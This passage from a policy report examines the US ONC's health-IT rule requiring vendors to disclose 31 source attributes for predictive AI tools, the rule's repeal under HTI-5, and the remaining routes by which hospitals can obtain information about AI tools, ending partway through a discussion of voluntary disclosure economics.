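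For some tools, though, the final rule was stricter than the proposal. The proposal would have exempted vendors from providing the information themselves when another company had developed the tool. The final rule removed that exemption for any tool the vendor supplied.

### The 31 fields

Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, calls the source attributes "AI model cards". Unlike an ordinary model card, they covered the finished tool, so a vendor whose drafting feature ran on an OpenAI model could not just pass on OpenAI's document about that model.

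The regulation, which ONC's *Decision support interventions* reproduces, sorted the fields into nine groups:

| Group | Fields | Examples | Fields a vendor could mark as unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed the tool, who funded it, what its output is | 0 |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended patients and users; whether the tool informs or replaces a clinician's decision | 0 |
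| Uses to avoid | 2 | Unsuitable settings, known risks and limitations | 0 |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Whose records the training data included; whether the tool uses race or age | 0 |
| Fairness in development | 2 | Steps to reduce bias | 0 |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on outside data, and where the data came from | 4 |
| Performance | 5 | Results on data from the same source as the training data; results on outside data; effects on patients' health | 3 |
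| Ongoing monitoring | 4 | How often the vendor checks the tool; results on local patients | 2 |
| Updates | 2 | How often the vendor updates the tool and corrects problems | 2 |

ONC based the list on seventeen sets of recommendations for reporting on predictive models. It favoured items that appeared in many of them, that users would understand, and that would help reveal bias or show whether a model worked outside the place where it was developed.

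Some of these fields would have been useful to a hospital with a sepsis model. For example, a vendor would have had to report in the known limitations field a weakness like the second Epic model's unreliable first-hour scores.

But ONC set no minimum score and did not say how vendors should measure validity or fairness. It also said the fields were not meant to include "detailed specifics around how input or output variables are defined". The conflicting accuracy figures from Epic and Michigan had shown that this was a serious gap. A vendor could have completed all 31 fields without giving a hospital enough information to interpret its accuracy figure.

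ONC left out this detail partly to protect trade secrets. Vendors and insurers had warned that competitors might reconstruct a model from the fields. ONC replied that medical journals already expect researchers to publish much of the same information, and that the public benefit outweighed any remaining risk. It still required vendors to disclose only nine kinds of input, including race, language, sex, date of birth and social circumstances. Antibiotic orders, the most questionable input to Epic's first sepsis model, were not among them.

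No field covered the standing prompt, the limit on how much text the model can read, or the model's version. Vendors had to give release and revision dates for rule-based reminders, which had their own list of 13 fields, but not for predictive tools.

### What vendors could leave out

Vendors could mark 11 of the 31 fields as unavailable. These included every field on how the tool had performed outside the vendor's own data. The only test results a vendor always had to give came from data with the same source as the training data, and such results tend to flatter a model. (The one-page table in ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) does not mark the two fields on updates as optional, but the regulation does.)

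The exemption existed because a new tool might not have been tested at another hospital yet. The software still had to mark the information as unavailable instead of leaving out the field. This is important for external validation, because a hospital that sees "not available" there learns that the tool may not have been tested elsewhere.

According to ONC's guide, the exemption ended if someone tested the tool at a customer's site and the vendor learned the result, which the vendor then had to add. If a hospital tested a tool and kept the results to itself, the rule did not make them available to other hospitals.

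The guide also relaxed the requirements for some of the other 20 fields. A vendor could state that information was unavailable and could not be re-created, for instance when it used a formula from a medical journal and had never seen the data behind it. A vendor that offers another company's language model can't see the training data either, but the guide did not specify whether the same allowance applied.

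The rule made an allowance for language models that take only free text as input. Vendors could state that variables such as race, language and social circumstances "were not included" in the training data. That may be true of structured data, where a patient's race has its own column, but ordinary text often mentions race and poverty, and a model can learn from those mentions. A hospital that relied on the vendor's statement might wrongly conclude that the model could not treat groups of patients differently.

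### Who could read and edit the fields

The vendor had to make the fields available to "a limited set of identified users", and each hospital decided who these users were. A hospital could include every nurse and doctor, or only the staff who bought and configured software. ONC had proposed letting any user open the information from the screen, directly or through a link, but dropped this after commenters warned that it would clutter the display and argued that most of the information was more useful to buyers than to clinicians treating patients.

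ONC thought the information would help both groups. A clinician, for example, might want to check whether a model worked well for patients like the one they are treating. Under the final rule, a clinician could do so only if the hospital had given them access.

The chosen users could also edit the fields and add new ones. If a hospital retested a model after three months and got a different result from the vendor's, it could replace the vendor's figure with its own, and the vendor was not responsible for the accuracy of the change. Hospitals could also have used the extra fields to record things the rule left out, such as changes to a prompt.

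These rights belonged to users of the software, so a hospital still choosing between vendors could not rely on the rule to see the fields for either product. ONC also prescribed no common format, which would have made products awkward to compare. Several commenters asked for one, and some wanted it to be machine-readable, but ONC found no agreed standard to adopt.

### Risk management and upkeep

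Vendors also had to analyse the risks of every predictive tool they supplied, take steps to reduce them, and set policies for how they acquired, managed and used data. ONC's regulation required the risk analysis to cover validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy.

The vendor had to publish a summary of this work online, where anyone could read it without registering or paying, and send the link to the organisation that certified its software. That organisation had to review the summary before issuing a certificate, and then post it on the federal list of certified products. Patients and researchers could therefore read how a vendor managed risk, but the 31 fields did not have to be public.

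The summaries could be quite general, because ONC let vendors decide how much detail to publish. Vendors could also choose their own methods and apply more rigour to some tools than to others. They did not have to review the risk management information of other companies whose tools they supplied, so a vendor could assess a drafting tool without reading OpenAI's account of the risks of the model inside it.

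Checks on the fields were also weak. To get certified, a vendor attested that its software met the decision support requirements. According to the May 2024 guide, there was no test procedure and testing was not required. ONC never intended certification to guarantee that a tool was good, but without testing, a hospital also could not treat the certificate as proof that the descriptions were accurate.

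From 1 January 2025, vendors had to review the fields, their risk management and the public summary, and update them "as necessary". The proposed rule would have required a review of risk management at least once a year, but the final rule set no interval. ONC explained that models and data change over time, and that an outdated description could lead a hospital to use a tool on the wrong patients. A vendor that replaced the language model inside a drafting tool had to correct any field that was no longer accurate. But no field covered the model's version, so the vendor could report new test results without saying that the model had changed.

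### How the rule applied to three tools

Epic developed its sepsis model and offers it to customers, so Epic had to complete the source attribute fields and manage the model's risks. For the second version, Epic could describe the general method and its own tests, but it might not know how well a locally trained copy worked. The hospital could enter its own results, but the rule did not require it to.

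HTI-1 explicitly treats a vendor as supplying a predictive tool if it builds another company's language model into what it offers customers and the result meets the rule's definition. If Epic's drafting feature meets that definition, Epic had to complete the source attribute fields for it, even though OpenAI had trained the model. OpenAI had no duties under the rule. HTI-1 calls a company in OpenAI's position an "other party" and sets no requirements for what that company must tell the vendor.

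The rule applied to companies only as suppliers of certified record software, so Epic had duties for its sepsis model only because it also sold the record system. A vendor that supplied an OpenAI model needed a contract to get any information from OpenAI that OpenAI had not published. ONC assumed that a vendor would be "well positioned" to provide the information because of its business relationship with the other company. But the rule did not require the vendor's contract to cover disclosure, and a model developer could refuse such a term. Epic might have enough customers to insist on one, but a small vendor probably would not, and it would have had to rely on public documents and its own tests.

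A vendor could have completed some fields without the model developer's help, because it decides what the feature is for and which patients it suits, and it can test the finished product itself. The fields on training data were harder to complete alone.

Suppose a hospital buys a triage app from a start-up and connects it to its record system. The app reads patient data from the record and shows its scores on the same screen as the record vendor's own tools. The rule required the vendor to provide source attribute fields for the app, but not to fill them in or ask the start-up for the information. The start-up had no duty under the rule. The fields stayed empty unless the hospital obtained the information, most likely by asking for it in the purchase contract, and entered it.

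ONC also agreed to leave out tools that hospitals built for themselves. Some hospitals had argued that they understood their own tools better than any vendor could and should not face the same requirements. But ONC noted that the clinicians who use such a tool may know nothing about how their colleagues developed or tested it.

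## Why did the US repeal the rule, and do the reasons hold?

ONC repealed the source attribute rule because it believed that almost nobody used the fields, that vendors found them costly, and that they were inconsistent with the Trump administration's AI policy. Vendors also fairly complained that the rule did not bind many of their competitors. But ONC's proposal cited no measurement of whether anyone used the fields, and ONC published it before the fields had been available for a full year.

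### From proposal to final rule

When ONC adopted the rule in HTI-1, it cited two of President Biden's executive orders, one on racial equity and one on AI. President Trump revoked both on 20 January 2025, less than three weeks after vendors' new duties began. Three days later, he ordered agencies to review what they had done under the revoked AI order. In April, the EHR Association, a trade group for record vendors, sent ONC a letter suggesting requirements to cut.

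ONC published its proposal, known as HTI-5, on 29 December 2025 and took comments until 27 February 2026. It released the final rule on 26 October 2026 and published it officially two days later. The rule takes effect on 28 December.

| | Proposal | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Certification requirements removed | 34 | 14 |
| Revised | 7 | 7 |
| Left unchanged | 19 | 39 |
| Estimated saving from the whole rule | $1.53 billion | $1.55 billion |

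Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the final rule as significantly scaled back. For example, ONC had proposed to remove all of the programme's separate privacy and security requirements, but Pennic reports that it kept the basic ones. The final rule still repeals the source attributes.

Vendors will no longer have to provide the fields, give users access to them or let users edit them. They also won't have to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supply or keep all this information up to date. Certified software must still let hospitals select and switch on decision support tools, including predictive ones. So a certificate will still show that the software can run a predictive tool, but the vendor won't have to describe the tool.

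The repeal also affects disclosure duties that predate HTI-1. The paragraphs that ONC removed covered rule-based reminders as well as AI. Since 2012, vendors had been required to give hospitals a few facts about each reminder. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the reminder's developer and revision date among them. Hospitals will therefore have a weaker right to information about an ordinary drug reminder than they had before the AI rule.

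### Who were the fields for?

According to the proposal, vendors had reported that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to use the fields during care. This is probably true. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert during a night shift, for example, is unlikely to stop and read about the model's training data.

The evidence for this is thin, though. ONC cited a letter of 16 April 2025 from the EHR Association, whose members wanted fewer requirements. By that date, the fields for predictive tools had been compulsory for only 15 weeks. Vendors did have more than ten years' experience with the older fields for reminders, so their impression deserves some weight.

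A bigger problem with repealing the fields for failing in bedside use is that clinicians at the bedside were not the main readers. ONC had accepted this in 2024, when it made that use optional by letting each hospital decide whether clinicians could open the fields at all.

Opponents of the repeal made much the same point. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the final rule, reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the fields. Some commenters said the real readers were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. The size of the majority proves little, because people who write to an agency are not a representative sample, but the objection is a good one. If one committee member reads that nobody has tested a tool on any data but the vendor's, and the committee then leaves the tool turned off, the field has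 affected every patient the tool would have scored.

The argument that the fields helped procurement teams is weaker, because a hospital still choosing a record system had no right to see them. The fields were more useful to a hospital that had already chosen a system and was deciding what to switch on.

### Did anyone use them?

ONC also made a broader claim that, if true, would answer the objection about committees. In its proposal, it said there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a single source attribute. It also said there was none linking the rule to better care, for example by leading a hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test one on its own patients. ONC concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals would find the information valuable when choosing tools.

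A lack of evidence counts against the fields only to the extent that useful fields would have produced evidence by then. Suppose ONC had initially thought the fields were equally likely to be useful or useless. If useful fields had an 80% chance of producing public evidence within a year, finding none should cut the probability that they are useful from 50% to 17%. If the chance was only 5%, finding none should cut it only to 49%.

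These percentages are invented, but the true chance was probably closer to 5% than to 80%. Research on hospital software is slow. The Michigan team's evaluation of Epic's first sepsis model came out three years after the model did, and Mass General Brigham took about two years to publish its test of the second. Researchers could not start studying the source attributes until vendors supplied them, and ONC published its proposal at the end of the first year.

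Much of the use of these disclosures would also leave no public record. A hospital committee that keeps a tool switched off because it dislikes the answer in a disclosure field has no particular reason to write a paper about it.

However, someone could have counted how often users looked at the source attributes, because record software can log what users open. Vendors were probably best placed to provide that count, but they were also the companies asking for fewer requirements. Elsewhere in the proposal, ONC used vendor figures to show that hospitals use a function for combining medication lists from different sources. It quoted test results in which Epic's customers had reconciled 66 million medications. It gave no comparable count for source attributes.

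ONC had also weakened its own ability to collect such figures. The medication counts came from a programme in which vendors test their certified software in real use and report the results. In June 2025, halfway through the first year of the source attributes, ONC announced that it would relax enforcement of that programme. This made vendors less likely to report evidence, so it is hard to give much weight to the lack of it.

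ONC's proposal cited both high use and low use as reasons to remove requirements. It argued that the requirement to record family health history could be removed because hospitals had adopted the function so widely that vendors would keep it anyway. It also argued for removing a requirement for privacy tags on patient summaries because only about 35 of 707 certified products supported them. Each argument is reasonable by itself, but together they make it hard to see what evidence would have persuaded ONC to keep a requirement. A count of how many people opened the source attributes might not have changed its decision.

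By October 2026 the fields had been available for almost 22 months, so the lack of public evidence of their use had become somewhat more telling. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's final position was that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care. That is a stronger claim than saying there is no public evidence of use, because it implies that someone knows how often clinicians opened them. The commentary gives no figure. It accepts that few clinicians read the fields at the bedside, but argues that the fields were meant for other readers.

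Medicare's own use of AI shows that a simple count can be informative. In a pilot called WISeR, private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic describes records, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, showing that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas and that 84% were approved after human clinical review. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or about 58%. Medicare was paying these companies and could demand their records, which is easier than measuring what happens inside thousands of hospitals. But this rate could be calculated only because someone recorded both the AI's decisions and the results of human review.

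None of this shows that people read the source attributes, and there are good reasons to suspect that many did not. Hospitals could limit access to a few staff, vendors could mark the most useful test results as unavailable, and nobody had agreed on a common format. A small hospital may have had no one who could interpret the information. ONC could have responded to these problems with a shorter list of fields, or with stricter requirements for the few that matter most. Its proposal included an alternative to removing all the privacy and security requirements, but no alternative to removing the source attributes.

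### The missing sepsis savings

In 2024, ONC predicted that the rule's benefits would be many times its costs, because hospitals with better information would choose more accurate tools. It estimated the benefits for two examples, sepsis and hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented. For sepsis, it forecast savings of up to $3 billion over ten years as hospitals moved to models that catch more cases. In the proposal to repeal the rule, ONC wrote that it had found no research showing that the fields had improved how hospitals evaluate and use AI, and that it understood the benefits were not appearing.

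The forecast was probably too optimistic. The financial gains depended on vendors publishing figures that hospitals could compare, hospitals reading them and switching to a better model, and clinicians acting on its alerts early enough to help patients. The rule was weak at the first step, because it did not require vendors to explain how they had defined sepsis or to give any results from outside their own data.

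The use of Epic's sepsis models gives ONC's position a little support. In August 2025, eight months after the disclosure duties began, more organisations were still using the first version than the more accurate second one, so information alone had not caused a rush to the better model. The evidence is weak because a hospital that switches has to train the new version on its own patients, and nobody knows how many would have switched without the rule.

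But ONC argued, in the first year of a ten-year forecast, that the savings had not appeared. It did not argue that the rule had been too vague to produce them. If vagueness was the problem, ONC could have fixed much of it by requiring vendors to say what they counted as a case of sepsis and when they stopped counting scores.

Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, a law firm's summary, describes ONC's reason as a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. That is a demanding standard for a product description. A hospital may need to know that a model's scores are unreliable in the first hour of a patient's stay, even if no study has measured whether disclosing this saves lives.

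### Rules for some companies and not for others

The vendors' best argument was that the rule was unfair, because Epic had to describe its sepsis model to hospitals while a start-up with a competing model did not. The EHR Association called this "simply unacceptable" in its letter. ONC replied in the proposal that it had tried to encourage more consistent transparency and had worked with other agencies, but that its legal powers were limited.

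The imbalance could hurt hospitals as well as vendors. Suppose a hospital committee compares two triage tools. The record vendor's tool comes with a list of known risks and a note that nobody has tested it elsewhere, while the start-up's tool comes with only a brochure. An inexperienced committee might choose the start-up's tool because it has read nothing bad about it. An experienced committee would treat the missing information as a warning, but a hospital with that much experience needs the rule less.

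This is a good argument for extending the duty to the start-up, but a much weaker one for repeal. Repeal treats the two companies equally by leaving the hospital without a right to information about either company's model. The fields on Epic's model were still informative even though a competitor's model had none.

ONC could not have extended the duty by itself. Congress or another agency with wider powers would probably have had to act. ONC therefore had to choose between an uneven rule and no rule. An uneven rule would still have covered much of what hospitals use, because so many AI features arrive inside the record system. The rule also applied where hospitals had the least bargaining power, since a hospital can turn down a start-up that refuses to answer questions but cannot easily replace its record system over one poorly documented feature.

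A consistent rule would require each company to describe its own product, which the repeal does not do. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* described the requirements as narrow but among the only federal protections for transparency in health care AI.

### The executive order and innovation

ONC also said that removing the fields would comply with the AI order that President Trump signed on 23 January 2025. That order required agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions taken under President Biden's AI order that conflicted with a new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI.

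The source attributes don't fit this description well. ONC first proposed them in April 2023, more than six months before President Biden signed the AI order. ONC acknowledged this in the repeal proposal but said that many of the rule's aims had matched those of the revoked order. An agency may reasonably follow a new president's priorities, and the new order helps explain why ONC acted when it did. But the new order required changes only to actions that conflicted with its policy of American dominance in AI, and a list of 31 fields conflicts with that policy only if it holds companies back. The order is also no reason to remove the older fields for rule-based reminders, which involve no AI.

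ONC relied on vendors' claims that the requirements were burdensome and harmful to innovation. Some of their complaints were specific and convincing. For example, vendors had to support predictive tools that used any item in the federal standard for health data, including phone numbers, which hardly any tool would need. ONC proposed to shorten the list of required data to the types such tools are likely to use. It could do this without changing the source attributes, which described the tools, because the list determined only which tools the software had to be able to run.

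The claim that disclosure slowed innovation has less support. Vendors kept releasing AI features while the rule was in force, and Memorial Health held back 50 from Epic alone. Vendors might have released more without the rule, and it may have hurt small vendors with few staff to write documentation more than it hurt Epic. But ONC said it wanted widespread use of high-quality AI. The number of products is a poor measure of that, and hospitals need some way to tell which products are high-quality.

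### ONC's answer to its critics

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC acknowledged in the final rule that transparency has value but removed the requirements anyway. It argued that the compliance burden discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Tom Keane, who heads ONC, said certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling".

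In 2024, ONC refused to exempt tools that the FDA regulates, because judging a device's safety is different from informing its users. That distinction still holds. Nonalgorithmic also points out that many decision support tools inside record systems fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. For those tools, ONC's answer leaves only the nondiscrimination rule, but a sepsis model can miss two-thirds of cases without discriminating against anyone.

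The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors, said on the day of the release that it was still evaluating the rule but was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations and dropped some proposals that worried it. The association did not mention source attributes in its short statement.

### What the saving leaves out

The health department's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers all of HTI-5, so it cannot be used as the cost of the source attributes. It is also a present value that assumes the savings continue forever, which makes it sound larger than it is. Pennic gives the annual equivalent as $108.1 million. The total barely changed between the proposal and the final rule, although ONC removed 20 fewer requirements than it had proposed. Either those 20 were cheap to meet or ONC changed its calculations.

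Repealing the source attributes may save vendors less than their complaints suggest. Vendors had already built the 31 fields into their software by the start of 2025, and they cannot recover that money through the repeal. The repeal also saves little on testing, because ONC's guide did not require it. The remaining costs come mostly from writing descriptions, keeping them accurate and managing risk, and vendors can reduce those costs only by doing less of this work.

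ONC wrote in the proposal that it expected no costs from the changes themselves. The only cost it estimated was $284,132 for the time people would spend reading the proposal. It did not estimate what hospitals would spend to get the same information in other ways, or what going without it might cost them. ONC's web page for the final rule, *HTI-5 Final Rule*, describes the benefit as lower compliance costs for developers.

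The old sepsis forecast of up to $3 billion over ten years averages $300 million a year, nearly three times the annual saving from all of HTI-5. The two figures come from different methods, and ONC no longer believes the sepsis forecast. But if a little over a third of the $3 billion had been real, the loss on sepsis alone would have cancelled out the saving from the entire rule.

ONC also said it did not expect its removals to change how vendors' products work. If vendors keep the fields and continue filling them in, the repeal will make little difference to hospitals or save vendors much. If vendors stop, each hospital that wants the information will have to ask for it separately, and a vendor with hundreds of customers may answer the same questions hundreds of times.

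## What can a US hospital still find out after the repeal?

From 28 December 2026, US hospitals will have to ask vendors for most information about the AI tools in their record systems, preferably in a contract. The law still helps only in places. The federal nondiscrimination rule puts its duties on hospitals instead of vendors, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mostly recommends explanations without requiring them, and a new Colorado law on AI documentation exempts nearly everything a hospital uses to treat patients.

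| Route | Whom it binds | What the hospital gets | Which tools escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nondiscrimination rule | Hospitals and others that receive federal health money | Nothing directly, because the hospital has to find the information itself | Tools that don't support clinical decisions |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Nobody, but vendors that follow it can avoid device regulation | An explanation of the tool's purpose, inputs and test results | Administrative tools |
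| Colorado's AI law | Developers of tools that influence important decisions about people | Known limits, intended uses and notice of updates, but only for tools used in employment decisions | Almost all patient care tools |
| Voluntary model cards | Nobody | Whatever the vendor fills in | Any tool whose vendor declines |
| Contracts | Vendors that sign them | Whatever the hospital negotiates | Tools under contracts without such terms |

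### The nondiscrimination rule

Hospitals must look for decision tools that might discriminate, but vendors have no matching duty to help them. The hospitals' duty comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The regulation on decision tools, *45 CFR 92.210* (2024), requires a hospital to make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure any of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one it finds.

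The 2024 rule's section on decision tools is still in force. A federal court in Mississippi voided parts of the rule in October 2025, but only where it extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. The US health department's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) lists the affected provisions, and the section on decision tools is not among them.

The rule is broader than the source attributes were in one way. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a law firm's summary, says it covers any tool that supports clinical decision-making, including a paper flowchart for triage. But it excludes software for billing or scheduling, which ONC's rule could cover. The duty to search is also limited to tools that use one of the listed characteristics as an input. A model can treat a group of patients badly without using race as an input, for example because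 it was trained on records of patients who had received too little care. The general ban on discrimination still applies to a hospital that uses such a model, but the hospital has no specific duty to identify such models.

The repeal makes a hospital's search harder because it ends the vendor's duty to disclose source attributes but leaves the hospital's duty to search in place. Those attributes showed whether a tool used inputs such as race or sex, which was much of what the hospital needed to know. A hospital that asks its vendor in writing and gets no answer has probably made some effort, but the regulation doesn't specify how much is enough.

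### The FDA's guidance on decision support

The FDA offers vendors a commercial reason to explain some of their tools. In a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress took certain decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency reissued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from three weeks earlier, sets out how it interprets the law's four conditions:

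1. The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and single test results.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A vendor that meets all four criteria avoids the FDA's device requirements. For the fourth, the FDA recommends that the vendor describe in plain language who the tool is for, what data it needs, how the developers built and tested it, and how well it performed. The software should also alert the clinician when patient information is missing or unexpected.

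In one FDA example, a vendor's software suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The vendor discloses summary results and that it trained the software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA would still treat the software as a device because the vendor hasn't adequately disclosed the inputs, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced each recommendation. This is stricter than ONC's rule, which let vendors keep most inputs to themselves.

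But the guidance consists of recommendations, and a vendor may meet the legal conditions in another way. The FDA's approach is also hard to reconcile with ONC's reason for the repeal. If clinicians are too busy to use such information during care, few will review the basis for a recommendation either, and the fourth condition protects patients less than it seems to. A vendor could meet that condition with an explanation that nobody opens, because the software need only be intended to make the review possible. The explanation may be more useful to a hospital committee, which can ask for it before the tool is switched on.

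The guidance sorts tools mainly by what data they use and how urgent the decision is:

| Tool | The FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Alert that detects sepsis | Device |
| Stroke triage software that indicates whether to transfer a patient | Device |
| Prediction of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device |
| Prediction of future cardiovascular events from routine data | The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if the clinician can review the basis |
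| List of treatment options drawn from clinical guidelines | Not a device if the clinician can review the basis |

Urgent tools are devices because a clinician in a hurry has no time to check the software's reasoning and is more likely to accept its suggestions. Epic's sepsis alert appears to be an urgent tool. If so, Epic can't use the fourth condition to keep the alert outside device regulation by explaining it, and a hospital has to rely on the FDA's requirements for devices. The guidance doesn't show whether the FDA has reviewed a particular product, so the hospital should ask the vendor. If the FDA has cleared the tool, it will usually have published a summary of the evidence.

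A tool that drafts replies to patients is harder to classify. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients is a device, but a clinician reviews these drafts before the patient sees them. Much of their content is administrative, though some drafts advise patients on symptoms.

The rules for language models may change soon. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks and monitor them after sale (FDA, 2026). Groups representing doctors and hospitals responded that developers should be accountable for these devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The FDA plans to draft advice on generative AI over the coming year and to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on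 AI, surgical robots next year*).

### Colorado's law

Colorado has come closer than the federal government to a general duty for AI developers to inform deployers, but its legislature exempted hospitals from most of it. The state passed its first AI law in 2024 and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers software that materially influences decisions about a person's access to things like jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care.

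Suppose a bank in Denver buys software that scores loan applicants. The vendor must describe the software's intended uses, known harmful uses, known limitations and, as far as it knows them, the categories of training data. It must also give instructions for monitoring and human review. If it withholds information the bank needs for its own notices to applicants, it must tell the bank that it is doing so.

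The vendor must also notify the bank of updates likely to affect the software's results, including changes to the model or its default settings. A vendor that replaced the language model inside its product would probably have to tell its customers. The source attributes had no field for such a change. But the Colorado law doesn't require vendors to disclose test results, so the bank could receive everything on the list without any accuracy figures.

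The law can also apply to the developer of a component, which might include a company that trains a language model. But it exempts a developer that didn't actually know its component had become part of such a tool. The law would probably not cover a general-purpose model that nobody marketed for these decisions.

The exemption for hospitals covers organisations subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and their "business associates", which are companies that handle patient data for them. A record vendor is normally a business associate, so if Epic supplies a sepsis model to a Denver hospital, the documentation duties don't apply and the hospital has no right to be told the model's known limits. It does have that right for software used for employment decisions, such as screening nurses for jobs, because the duties apply to that software.

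The 2024 law would have given hospitals more information. It exempted HIPAA organisations only in limited circumstances, such as when a clinician had to act on the AI's recommendation, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The new law also exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees, and tools used solely to draft or summarise information for human review of administrative work.

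After the repeal, a hospital that uses AI to decide who qualifies for financial help must still explain the software's role to the patient, but the software's vendor, if it is a business associate, doesn't have to explain the software to the hospital.

Enforcement will be limited at first. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would take less than half of one employee's time. The attorney general's office published interim draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) quotes the office's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The Chamber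 wanted a binding delay of at least a year.

A lawsuit has also put enforcement on hold. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026, and LawFuel reports that the resulting stay covers the new law too. The stay lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a request that xAI will file once the state finishes its rules. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the stay was still in place in early October. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that the start date has not moved. Vendors may therefore have duties in January that the state cannot yet enforce.

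### Voluntary model cards

The best-known voluntary substitute for the source attributes is a model card from the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The card has space for a tool's developer, intended use, known risks, training data and test results. The coalition designed it partly to help vendors comply with ONC's rule, so after the repeal vendors have one less reason to fill it in.

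In September 2025 the coalition and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published guidance on using AI responsibly. It advised hospitals to assess AI tools for risk and bias, monitor them in use, report safety problems and set up a body to oversee AI. The guidance was voluntary and addressed to hospitals, so it did not require vendors to answer their questions. It could still help a hospital, because a vendor that gets the same request from many accredited customers has a reason to prepare one good answer.

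It is unclear how many vendors complete the card or how many hospitals ask for it. A shared format would solve one problem with the source attributes, which were hard to compare between products. But because the card is voluntary, vendors with good results have the most reason to complete it, and it may be missing for the tools hospitals most need to know about.

### What to put in a contract

A contract can give a hospital more than ONC's rule ever did, if the vendor agrees to it. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 source attributes into their purchase agreements and require new answers with every model update. That is a sensible start, but a hospital that copied the 31 fields would also copy their gaps. It should ask for several other things:

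| Term | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|
| The definitions behind each test result | Epic and Michigan got very different accuracy figures for one sepsis model, largely because they defined sepsis differently |
| The model version, the standing prompt and the data that the software sends to the model | Tests of the model alone don't show how the finished product behaves |
| Notice before a change, with time to retest | A new model or prompt can change the output overnight |
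| A period of silent testing | The hospital can compare the tool's output with what happened to its own patients before clinicians see it |
| Access to usage logs and the vendor's error reports | The hospital can audit the tool, and learn which mistakes other customers have found |
| Permission to share test results | Smaller hospitals can use the findings of larger ones |
| A statement of what the vendor is withholding | The hospital can tell a missing answer from a reassuring one |

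The last term is adapted from Colorado's law, and a hospital can ask for it in any state.

A vendor can only promise information that it has or can get. The hospital has no contract with OpenAI, so it should ask the record vendor to pass on the documents the vendor receives about the model, including notices of known problems. The vendor may have to refuse if its agreement with OpenAI keeps those documents confidential, but the hospital would then at least learn that such an agreement exists.

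Record vendors rarely publish their contracts, so it is difficult to say what their standard terms let them withhold. The Dutch researchers could not publish the prompts for their drafting tool, but the San Diego researchers published the model version behind Epic's summary tool and the tool's limit on text length. Vendors may therefore be willing to negotiate over some of these details, and asking takes a hospital little effort.

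Timing is a bigger obstacle, because a hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract for a record system, and many hospitals signed theirs before these AI features existed. Their next opportunity may come when the vendor wants them to adopt a new feature. A hospital has some influence if it says it will leave the feature off until it gets the test results, especially if several other customers say the same.

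Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record how often staff override alerts or reverse a tool's output, and how long each review takes. The hospital produces this information itself, so no vendor can withhold it.

### Will vendors supply the information anyway?

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a respectable economic argument that vendors will disclose the quality of their products even if no law requires it. It is often called the unravelling argument because sellers lose the ability to stay silent one step at a time.

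Suppose four vendors sell sepsis models that catch 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of cases, and a hospital will pay $1,000 for each percentage point. If no vendor discloses its model's rate, the hospital expects the average, 50%, and offers $50,000 for any of the models. The best vendor can get $80,000 by proving that its model catches 80%. The three silent vendors now average 40%, so the hospital cuts its offer to $40,000, and the second vendor gains by disclosing too. This continues until only the worst vendor is silent, and the hospital can infer that its model catches 20%.

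| Model catches | Price if the vendor proves it | Price if it joins the silent vendors | Discloses if proof is free? | Discloses if proof costs $15,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
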